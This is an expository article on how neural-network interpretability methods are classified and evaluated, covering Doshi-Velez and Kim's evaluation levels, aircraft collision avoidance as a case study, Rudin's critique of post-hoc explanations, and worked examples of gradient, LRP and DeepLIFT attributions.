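# How methods for interpreting neural networks are classified and evaluated: Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation and Zhang et al.'s survey

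## What is being explained, and when is an explanation needed?

Interpretability research aims to make trained machine learning models understandable to people. A model learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so even its engineers may be unable to say why it refused one applicant a loan but gave one to another. Interest in the problem grew quickly, and in early 2017 a Google Scholar search returned more than 20,000 related publications from the previous five years. But researchers had reached little agreement on what "interpretability" meant or how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

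*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a definition of interpretability and three levels at which to test explanations. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020), accepted by an IEEE journal in July 2021, reviewed methods for interpreting neural networks and sorted them along three dimensions.

### A network small enough to read

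A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve. For a single neuron Zhang and colleagues write this as

y = σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

where the xᵢ are the inputs, the wᵢ the weights, b the bias and σ the curve, or activation function. A common choice for σ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Neurons between the inputs and the final output are hidden neurons, and they usually sit in layers. Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's outputs with known answers on many examples, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Once training ends, the weights stay as they are.

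Suppose a bank wants to flag suspicious card payments and gives a network two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the card is in use abroad and 0 if it is in use at home. The second, x₂, records the same thing about the customer's phone. A payment looks suspicious when card and phone are in different countries. Two hidden neurons and one output neuron are enough:

h₁ = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5)

h₂ = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15)

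y = σ(10h₁ − 10h₂ − 5)

| Card | Phone | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | home | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| abroad | home | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| home | abroad | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| abroad | abroad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

This network has nine weights and biases, and a patient reader can work out what they do. The neuron h₁ is active when the card or the phone is abroad, or both are. The neuron h₂ is active only when both are abroad, and the output is high when h₁ is active without h₂. The individual weights are misleading. Using the card abroad raises the output from 0.01 to 0.99 if the phone is at home, but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.01 if the phone is abroad. Yet both weights on the card input are +10, which suggests that using the card abroad always changes the output in the same direction.

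Many interpretation methods therefore use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. For the card input, the gradient is about +0.005 when the card and phone are both at home and about −0.005 when both are abroad. For the flagged payment, with the card abroad and the phone at home, it is exactly zero. The output is at a peak there, so a tiny change in the card input has no effect, even though moving the card all the way home would clear the payment.

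Real networks are too complex for a person to understand by reading through them. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, has 62 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues note that a neuron in a high layer may respond to a mixture of patterns with no obvious name. Even listing the rules that switch on a single neuron is hard, because each rule can require, forbid or ignore each yes-or-no input. That makes 3ⁿ possible rules for n inputs, or about 3.5 billion for twenty.

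Removing the hidden layer does not necessarily make a model's weights easy to interpret. A linear model has one weight per input, but *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

### Incomplete problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it "in understandable terms to a human". They began from a dictionary entry, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Under their definition, interpretability depends on the listener as well as on the model. The bank's nine numbers may be enough of an explanation for an engineer but mean nothing to the customer. Zhang and colleagues keep the definition but add that explanations should ideally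 be logical rules in terms from the relevant field.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want more from a model than accuracy. They also want it to be safe, fair and respectful of privacy, among other things. If researchers have defined such a goal formally, as they have for some notions of fairness and privacy, they can test for it directly and need no explanation. Otherwise, a person has to look at the model's reasoning and judge whether it is sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore attribute the need for interpretability to what they call incompleteness in the formalisation of the problem.

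A problem is incomplete when its statement leaves out something that matters, so that nobody can say how large the resulting error is. This differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. A radar system may give an uncertain position for a missile, for example, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and include it in their calculations. The uncertainty caused by a small data set or a poor sensor can also be quantified.

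Lipton had made a similar argument the year before. The usual scores only compare a model's predictions with the right answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must care about something those scores leave out. His best example comes from work by Caruana and colleagues on a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because they had died less often in the data, but they had done so because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients less of the care that had kept them alive. Training on more records of the same kind would only have strengthened the pattern. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have known at once that something was wrong.

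Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this sort. In science, the goal is knowledge, which nobody can write down as a quantity to maximise. In safety, engineers cannot list every way in which a complex system might fail. For example, Zhang and colleagues recount that one group of researchers changed an image classifier's answer with alterations invisible to people, and that another made pictures resembling white noise which networks labelled as objects with 99.99% confidence. In ethics, a lender may want a "fair" classifier but be unable to define fairness fully, or may guard against the biases it thought of and miss others.

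Objectives can also be mismatched, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. The last situation is a trade-off between two aims, such as privacy and prediction accuracy. It fits the argument a little awkwardly, since both aims may have exact definitions. The unknown is how much of one must be given up to improve the other.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also considered the matter urgent because a European legal "right to explanation" was due by 2018. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that EU data protection law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions such as credit refusals, and that handing over the algorithm does not meet this demand.

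Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are unnecessary for some systems, such as those that choose online advertisements, sort mail by postal code, or keep aircraft from colliding. They see no need for one when a bad result has no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well and validated the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections.

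Peng (2017) replied within weeks, in *When do we need interpretability?*, that systems can't be reliably divided into those that need interpretability and those that don't. He wrote that a lack of interpretability is fine until something goes wrong, and then the people who must repair the system need to know what they can adjust to change its behavior.

### The case of aircraft collision avoidance

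The claim that a system needs no explanation is easy to accept for ad servers and postal code sorting. It is harder to accept for aircraft collision avoidance systems, because there it rests entirely on validation. These systems are also well documented.

TCAS II, the standard collision avoidance system on airliners, tracks nearby aircraft that carry transponders and instructs the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009), US regulators have required it since the end of 1993 on air carrier aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe such systems as computing their output without human intervention. The computer does work out the instruction alone, but a pilot has to carry it out. Pilots train to obey these instructions immediately, according to slides from the NTSB (2026),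 the US accident investigation board.

Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar's *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* reports a validation of TCAS that simulated more than a million encounters in a model of US airspace. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. When both aircraft had TCAS, the risk of a near mid-air collision was 2.3% of the risk without it if both crews obeyed, and 9.7% if only one did.

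That second condition was the weak one. TCAS II chose its instructions on the assumption that the pilot would follow them. If one pilot did something else, perhaps because an air traffic controller had just given a contrary order, the software could keep an instruction that no longer separated the aircraft instead of reversing it. Recordings from the airspace around Boston showed that most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly, and a fair number moved the wrong way. These data are hard to reconcile with Doshi-Velez and Kim's use of collision avoidance as their example of a system that its users trust.

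European analysts had predicted a flaw in the reversal logic, and monitoring programmes then found it in twelve known incidents. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, lists the flaw as a contributing factor in the 2001 Yaizu accident in Japan and the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany. Zeitlin and colleagues estimated the resulting risk at about one collision every four years over Europe, which is above the international safety target. This estimate is rough because it rests on two events at one airline, and the 95% interval for how often such encounters occur spans a factor of thirty.

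Under the proposed correction, the software would monitor its own aircraft's vertical speed and stop assuming that the aircraft was following its instructions once it clearly wasn't. In simulations of the vulnerable encounters, this cut near collisions by 46%. Version 7.1 of TCAS II later revised the reversal logic.

This looks like incompleteness in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense. The problem statement did not properly account for pilots who disobey, and no number of simulations with obedient pilots would have revealed this. Years of validation left the problem statement incomplete, so the evidence supports Peng on this point.

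A crew with seconds to act had no use for an explanation, but the engineers needed to understand the system. They could find the faulty assumption and change it because people had designed TCAS II's logic by hand. If the same behaviour had been spread over millions of trained weights, monitoring might still have revealed the incidents, but the repair would have been much harder.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, defines more of the problem numerically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the standards body RTCA accepted it as the replacement in September 2018. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes how the software picks its advice from a table that assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an alert, which makes the trade-off between safety and nuisance explicit. Engineers still have to test the system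 against a model of how aircraft behave near one another, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) warns that data for such models may be lacking when new types of aircraft appear.

Engineers working on aircraft collision avoidance have also wanted explanations. In 2017, the same year Doshi-Velez and Kim exempted the field from needing them, *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* presented decision trees, at most four questions deep, that sorted simulated near collisions by cause. In one group, one aircraft accelerated towards the other so late that a pilot with a five-second reaction time could not have escaped, and probably no collision avoidance system could have helped. Knowing which failures are of this kind helps designers.

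Some gaps would not show up in any explanation of the software's reasoning. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) states that the airliner's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) worked as designed, but that existing altitude limits prevented it from telling the crew to manoeuvre. The crew heard only the warning "Traffic. Traffic.", at 448 feet and about 20 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-02*. The problem was the limits the designers had placed on the software at low altitude, not an error in its calculations that an explanation could have revealed.

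### The kind of explanation and the evidence for it

Suppose the bank's customer asks why the network flagged her payment, which she made abroad while her phone was at home. An analyst answers with the gradient. This explanation is easy to classify. The analyst produced it after training, it concerns a single decision, it required access to the network's internals, and it takes the form of an attribution, meaning a score for each input's part in the result. But the scores for both inputs are zero, so the explanation is worthless even though the classification is correct.

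A colleague offers a different explanation, that the network flagged the payment because the card was abroad. It is also easy to classify, and it sounds better, but somebody has to test it to find out whether it is any good.

The bank could show the explanation to volunteers and ask them what the network will do when the card and phone are both abroad. Anyone who relied on the explanation would expect another flag, but the network outputs 0.01. Doshi-Velez and Kim would count this as a human-grounded test. A program could run a similar check without people by changing the inputs and recording the outputs, which would be a functionally-grounded test. The bank could also give such explanations to its fraud investigators and see whether they catch more fraud, which would be an application-grounded test.

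Methods can be classified by the kind of explanation they produce, and evaluations by the evidence they give that an explanation is good. Researchers have often treated the kind of explanation as if it were evidence that the explanation is good. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a common practice in which an author declares a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or linear models with few inputs, and then looks for the best model within that class without asking whether people understand the result.

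The practice also leaves no way to compare models from different classes. One model may use only five inputs, while another compares each new case with five typical examples, or prototypes. The two are equally sparse, but a prototype can hold far more information than a single input. Only a test with people could show whether they handle five prototypes as easily as five inputs.

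## How are interpretation methods sorted?

Most surveys sort interpretation methods by whether they are post-hoc or built-in, local or global, and model-agnostic or model-specific.

### Did anyone change the model to get the explanation?

A post-hoc method explains an existing model without changing it. Built-in interpretability comes from choosing or training the model so that people can follow it, for example by keeping a decision tree short. Murdoch (2019) calls this kind "model-based".

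Explanations that look alike can belong to opposite categories. Lipton describes a post-hoc method that supports a diagnosis with similar past cases. It records how a trained network's hidden neurons respond to the new case, then finds the earlier cases that produced the closest responses.

A network with a prototype layer also points to similar examples. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one that identifies birds. During training, the layer picks out parts of the training images, such as the head of a blue jay. The network then labels a new bird by adding up its weighted similarities to those parts. The comparison produces the prediction, unlike in the method Lipton describes, where the network would have given the same diagnosis if nobody had looked for similar cases.

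### Does the explanation cover one input or all of them?

A local explanation gives the reasons for one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's whole logic. A global explanation still applies when the input changes, but a local one has to be computed again. The bank's gradients are local because they change from one payment to the next. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can give a very different saliency map.

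Some models provide both kinds of explanation. In a decision tree, the whole tree is a global explanation, and the path that one case takes through it is a local one. A full tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 questions, but each case passes through only ten of them. Such a tree may be too big to understand as a whole, even if the reason for each decision is easy to read.

### Does the method need the model's internals?

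A model-agnostic method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works even if the model can be reached only through a web form. A model-specific method needs access to something inside the model, such as a neural network's gradients.

A method's classification depends on what it uses, regardless of what its inventors intended. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found that several methods presented as ways to explain neural networks used only the networks' outputs, so they could explain any other kind of model too.

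### Six methods on the three axes

Gradient saliency colours each pixel of an image according to the gradient of the model's output with respect to that pixel. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model that approximates the original near that input. A global surrogate tree is a decision tree fitted to imitate the model over all inputs. To find a concept activation vector, a researcher chooses a concept, such as stripes, and finds the direction in a hidden layer that separates striped images from others. The researcher then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the output for a class such as "zebra".

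| Method | Post-hoc or built-in | Local or global | Agnostic or specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | built-in | both: the tree is global, a path is local | specific, though surveys seldom ask |
| Gradient saliency | post-hoc | local | specific |
| LIME | post-hoc | local | agnostic |
| Global surrogate tree | post-hoc | global | agnostic |
| Concept activation vectors | post-hoc | global, for one class at a time | specific |
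| Network with a prototype layer | built-in | local for each prediction; the list of prototypes is global | specific, though surveys seldom ask |

Surveys disagree about where some methods belong, but these placements follow from the three questions.

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, but two are impossible because model-agnostic methods are always post-hoc. These methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they need a finished model to query and cannot alter its design or training. Post-hoc methods can be model-specific, as gradient saliency is.

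Built-in explanations are all model-specific, because people get them by reading the model itself, so authors usually apply the third axis, model-specific or model-agnostic, only to post-hoc methods. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, separates interpretability by design from post-hoc interpretability, then divides only the post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. Søgaard reviewed ten taxonomies and found that most distinguish local from global and built-in from post-hoc. He argues that their other dimensions are redundant or inconsistent.

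The axes classify explanations, and a single model can have explanations of several kinds. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an earlier edition of Molnar's book, points out that people can also apply post-hoc methods to models that are already interpretable. For example, someone could run LIME on a short decision tree.

### Rule extraction in the 1990s

The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods predates those terms. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method for turning a trained network into if-then rules to 1988. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) then classified these methods, partly by how much of the network's internal structure they use. Decompositional methods extract rules from each neuron and combine them,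 while pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs.

A decompositional method applied to the bank's network treats each neuron as either on or off. It finds that h₁ is on when the card or the phone is abroad, that h₂ is on when both are, and that the output is high when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. Combining these gives a rule for the whole network: flag the payment if the card or the phone is abroad, but not both.

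A pedagogical method runs the network on the four possible inputs and records which ones the network flags. This produces an equivalent pair of rules: flag if the card is abroad and the phone is at home, and flag if the phone is abroad and the card is at home. The method gives no information about h₁ and h₂, and would produce the same rules for a network that computed the same outputs differently.

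The decompositional method works here because the hidden neurons' activations are all close to 0 or 1, which may not be true in other networks. The pedagogical method doesn't require this, but testing every input is rarely feasible, since even twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dealt with this by choosing the queries carefully. Their program, Trepan, builds a global surrogate tree. An ordinary tree-building algorithm splits its training examples at every question, so it has few left with which to choose the questions near the bottom. Trepan generates extra inputs that fit the path so far and has the network label them, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. To decide which node n of the tree to expand next, it computes

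f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The tree therefore grows where it can remove the most disagreement.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and tested them on four data sets. They also trained trees directly on the data with a standard algorithm, C4.5.

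| Task | Network accuracy | Trepan tree accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Trepan's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the trees trained directly, and came within three percentage points of the networks' accuracy. Craven and Shavlik also wanted the trees to be comprehensible, but found this "problematic to measure". They instead counted the questions and symbols in each tree, and no one tested whether people understood the trees.

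Guidotti and colleagues equate pedagogical methods with model-agnostic ones and decompositional methods with model-specific ones. Andrews and colleagues also described "eclectic" methods, which examine the network's neurons but produce rules that map inputs directly to outputs. These methods need access to the network's internals, so today they would count as model-specific.

The word "local" has changed its meaning since then. It now refers to explaining a single prediction, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues record an early survey that called pedagogical methods "global" and the others "local", meaning that they worked on one part of the network at a time.

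The 1995 scheme also included the quality of the extracted rules, judged by their accuracy, agreement with the network, consistency across training runs and comprehensibility. It thus classified methods by both the kind of explanation they produce and the evidence for it. Most later surveys of rule extraction kept mainly the division by how much a method uses the network's internal structure.

### Lipton's and Guidotti's schemes

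Lipton's 2016 paper separates transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is about what else people can learn from the model. He describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. The third level, algorithmic transparency, is about training, for instance whether anyone can prove that training will settle on a unique solution.

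Transparency is not quite the same as built-in interpretability. The bank's network is simulatable because anyone with a calculator can work through its nine weights and biases. That would be true even if the bank had never wanted an explanation. Conversely, someone may choose a decision tree for its readability and end up with one too large to follow. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy version of any of them.

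He also says that the line between transparency and post-hoc explanation is "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques are meant to show what a model's parameters mean. Other post-hoc techniques reveal little about the model. In one system he describes, one model chose actions in a game and a second model, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, explained the strategy in words. The second model's explanations could sound plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions.

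Guidotti and colleagues organised the field by the problem a researcher wants to solve. A black box here is a function from inputs to labels whose workings people cannot follow. In model explanation, the researcher looks for a readable model that imitates the black box on all inputs. In outcome explanation, the readable model only has to account for the black box's output on one input. In inspection, the researcher produces a picture or text that shows something about the black box's behaviour, such as a plot of its output against one feature. In transparent design, the researcher trains a readable model directly on the data instead of explaining a black box.

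Model explanation corresponds to global post-hoc methods, outcome explanation to local post-hoc methods, and transparent design to built-in interpretability. Inspection is neither clearly local nor clearly global. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) built on this scheme and also listed the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods.

Guidotti and colleagues also distinguish accuracy from fidelity. Accuracy is how often the surrogate c gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the black box b. A surrogate is meant to imitate the black box, so one with high fidelity repeats most of the black box's mistakes.

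### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation

Rudin argues that people should use models with built-in interpretability, rather than black boxes with post-hoc explanations, for high-stakes decisions such as those about parole or medical treatment.

Her central argument is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it could replace the model. For example, the rule "flag if card and phone are in different countries" gives the right answer for all four inputs to the bank's network, so the bank could delete the network and use the rule. An explanation that doesn't match completely is wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Trepan's trees disagreed with their networks in 4% to 14% of cases.

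An explanation can predict every output correctly and still misdescribe the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS appears not to be linear. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond those correlations. The linear model could not settle the question because it might have reached similar scores using different features.

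Rudin argues that saliency maps leave out too much. She shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses it.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to surrogates, including LIME's local ones. Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates the black box, and gradient saliency isn't a separate model. The zero gradient for the flagged payment was correct, but it left out too much to be useful. A local explanation can also be true without replacing the model. "This payment would have cleared if the card had been at home" is correct, but it doesn't explain other payments. Some post-hoc explanations are therefore accurate but incomplete, and these can mislead people as badly as wrong ones.

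Rudin's case also depends on there being something better to use. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. Her main example is a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three priors.

On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

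(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The constant λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

In Trepan's results, the trees trained directly were between 3 and 13.5 points less accurate than the networks, which seems to count against Rudin. She blames algorithms such as C4.5, which choose one question at a time and never search for the best tree overall. The protein-coding data partly support her. C4.5 produced a tree with 155 questions and 90.3% accuracy, so it missed a smaller and better tree that Trepan found, which had ten questions, though more complicated ones, and 91.4% accuracy. But Trepan needed the network to find that tree, and the network was more accurate than either tree.

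Her evidence for images is thinner. She reports that prototype networks, which she helped develop, are about as accurate as the networks they came from. Lipton raises a different difficulty. In one medical study, he and his colleagues found that linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only with heavily engineered inputs. The weights were easy to read, but it was hard to say what the inputs represented.

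Rudin suggests that regulators could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

### The reply from medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but disputes that an explanation has to reproduce that reasoning to be useful. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and other people rely on those explanations anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models they know to be false.

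The best evidence Hatherley and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with help from a black-box system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps. The maps made experts more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite experiments by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

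They acknowledge that in some other studies, explanations made people rely too heavily on the system or made the human-AI team perform worse. One study found that post-hoc methods gave reassuring explanations even for untrained models. They think developers can reduce these risks, for instance by having doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's.

Which side is right depends on what the explanation is for. Rudin's objection holds for anyone who wants to know whether COMPAS uses race, because they need an explanation that is faithful to its calculations. A radiologist deciding whether to accept a reading needs help telling good readings from bad ones. An imperfect explanation might provide that help, but finding out requires an experiment.

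The radiology result doesn't refute Rudin's other premise, that an equally accurate interpretable model is usually available. The study compared a black box with saliency maps to the same black box without them, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with the kind of model Rudin recommends. Hatherley and colleagues say little about this premise, beyond noting that transparent models can struggle to match black boxes.

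## How do post-hoc, local, model-specific methods work?

Most methods of this kind produce attributions, which Zhang and colleagues regard as only implicit explanations. A saliency map, for example, marks parts of an image, and the viewer has to infer that the network gave its answer because of those parts.

The main methods differ in how they divide the credit for an output among the inputs. A function with two inputs is enough to show how:

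f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

The function adds two non-negative pieces of evidence, x₁ and x₂, and caps the sum at 1. For the input (1, 0.5), the evidence adds up to 1.5, so the output is 1. Most of the methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0, which leaves one unit of output to divide between x₁ and x₂.

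A network with one hidden neuron can compute this function:

h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

y = 1 − h

ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this network to illustrate saturation. Once the inputs add up to more than 1, h is zero and the output stops responding to either input.

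### Gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient method scores each feature xᵢ by its gradient, or slope, ∂f/∂xᵢ. It computes the gradients by working backwards from the output to the inputs, multiplying the slopes of the steps along the way. The method needs the network's weights and activations, but only one backward pass.

At (1, 0.5), the total input to h is −0.5, where ReLU has zero slope, so the attribution is (0, 0). At (0.4, 0.2), below the cap, the gradient would be (1, 1).

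Even where the gradient isn't zero, it is a rate of change, not a share of the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) says that for a network that detects cars, the gradient shows what makes an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car.

Gradient times input turns the slope into an amount:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model without a bias, each score is a weight times an input, and the scores add up to the output. The scores also add up to the output in ReLU networks without biases. At (0.4, 0.2) the method gives scores of (0.4, 0.2), which add up to the output of 0.6. At (1, 0.5) it still gives (0, 0), because the slopes there are zero and multiplying them by the inputs gives zero.

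The scores can also jump when the input changes only slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). Gradient times input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.99 and a score of 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, a method that passes the output's value, rather than its slope, back through the network. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons below it, and the total should stay the same from layer to layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which splits at each junction without loss.

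Researchers have proposed several rules for dividing the relevance. One of the simplest is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) × Rₖ

where Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the layer below, and wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight between them if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neuron k thus shares its relevance among the neurons that pushed its activation up, in proportion to how hard each one pushed. Other rules also give negative relevance to neurons that pushed it down. LRP needs the activations and weights of every layer, and someone has to choose a rule for each.

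In the network above, the neuron h is at zero, and the whole output of 1 comes from the output neuron's bias. Under this rule, no relevance reaches the inputs, so the attribution is (0, 0).

Montavon and colleagues recommend using LRP on networks whose biases are zero or negative, and both biases here are +1. A different network follows their advice and computes the same function for all non-negative inputs:

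u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = u − v

At (1, 0.5), u is 1.5, v is 0.5 and y is 1. All of the output's relevance goes to u because v has a negative weight. The inputs contributed 1 and 0.5 to u, so they receive relevances of 2/3 and 1/3. LRP can therefore assign credit where the gradient is zero, but here that depends on how the network computes the function.

LRP's attributions also depend on the rule. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to aⱼwⱼₖ, whatever its sign. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that this rule gives the same result as gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases.

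The positive-weights rule removes some of the jumps. Montavon and colleagues show this with a small network that computes max(x₁, x₂). At (1.01, 1), gradient times input gives (1.01, 0), and at (1, 1.01) it gives (0, 1.01), so a tiny change in the input moves all the credit from one feature to the other. For the same two inputs, the positive-weights rule gives (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51).

### DeepLIFT

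Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to deal with saturation directly. It runs the network on the baseline as well as on the input and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then uses the average slope between the baseline and the input in place of the slope at the input. For a neuron with one incoming total z and activation a, this average slope, or multiplier, is

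m = Δa / Δz

where Δ means the value on the input minus the value on the baseline.

| Quantity | On the baseline (0, 0) | On the input (1, 0.5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total going into h | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Activation of h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier of h is −1 / −1.5, or 2/3. DeepLIFT multiplies it by the weights on either side of h, which are both −1, so each input has a multiplier of 2/3 on the output. Multiplying by the inputs' differences of 1 and 0.5 gives contributions of 2/3 and 1/3. The contributions are the same for the second network, and they always add up to the change in the output.

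DeepLIFT needs access to every layer, as LRP does, and also needs a baseline. It is fast because it takes only one backward pass after the network has run on the input and the baseline.

This version, called the Rescale rule, can assign credit poorly when one feature cancels another. For min(x₁, x₂) computed with one ReLU, it gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs matter. Their second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative parts of each neuron's total separately. It averages each part's effect when it is added first and when it is added second, which splits the credit equally for min(x₁, x₂).

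They also trained a network on simulated DNA, and one of its tasks was to detect whether two patterns were both present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed the importance of one pattern. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this.

### Integrated gradients and its two axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) noted in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when an attribution looks wrong, the method may have failed or the network may really behave strangely. Because this makes attribution methods hard to test, they decided on properties that any such method should have and looked for one that had them.

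The first axiom is sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, the method must give that feature some credit. The gradient breaks this axiom. The bank's flagged payment differs from a payment at home only in the card's location, yet the gradient with respect to location is zero.

The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires attributions to be the same for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Training can settle on either network by chance, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that credit for an output shouldn't depend on which one training produces. LRP gave attributions of (0, 0) for one network and (2/3, 1/3) for another that computes the same function over the permitted inputs.

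DeepLIFT agreed with itself in that case, but Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of equivalent networks on which it does not:

first network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

second network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second.

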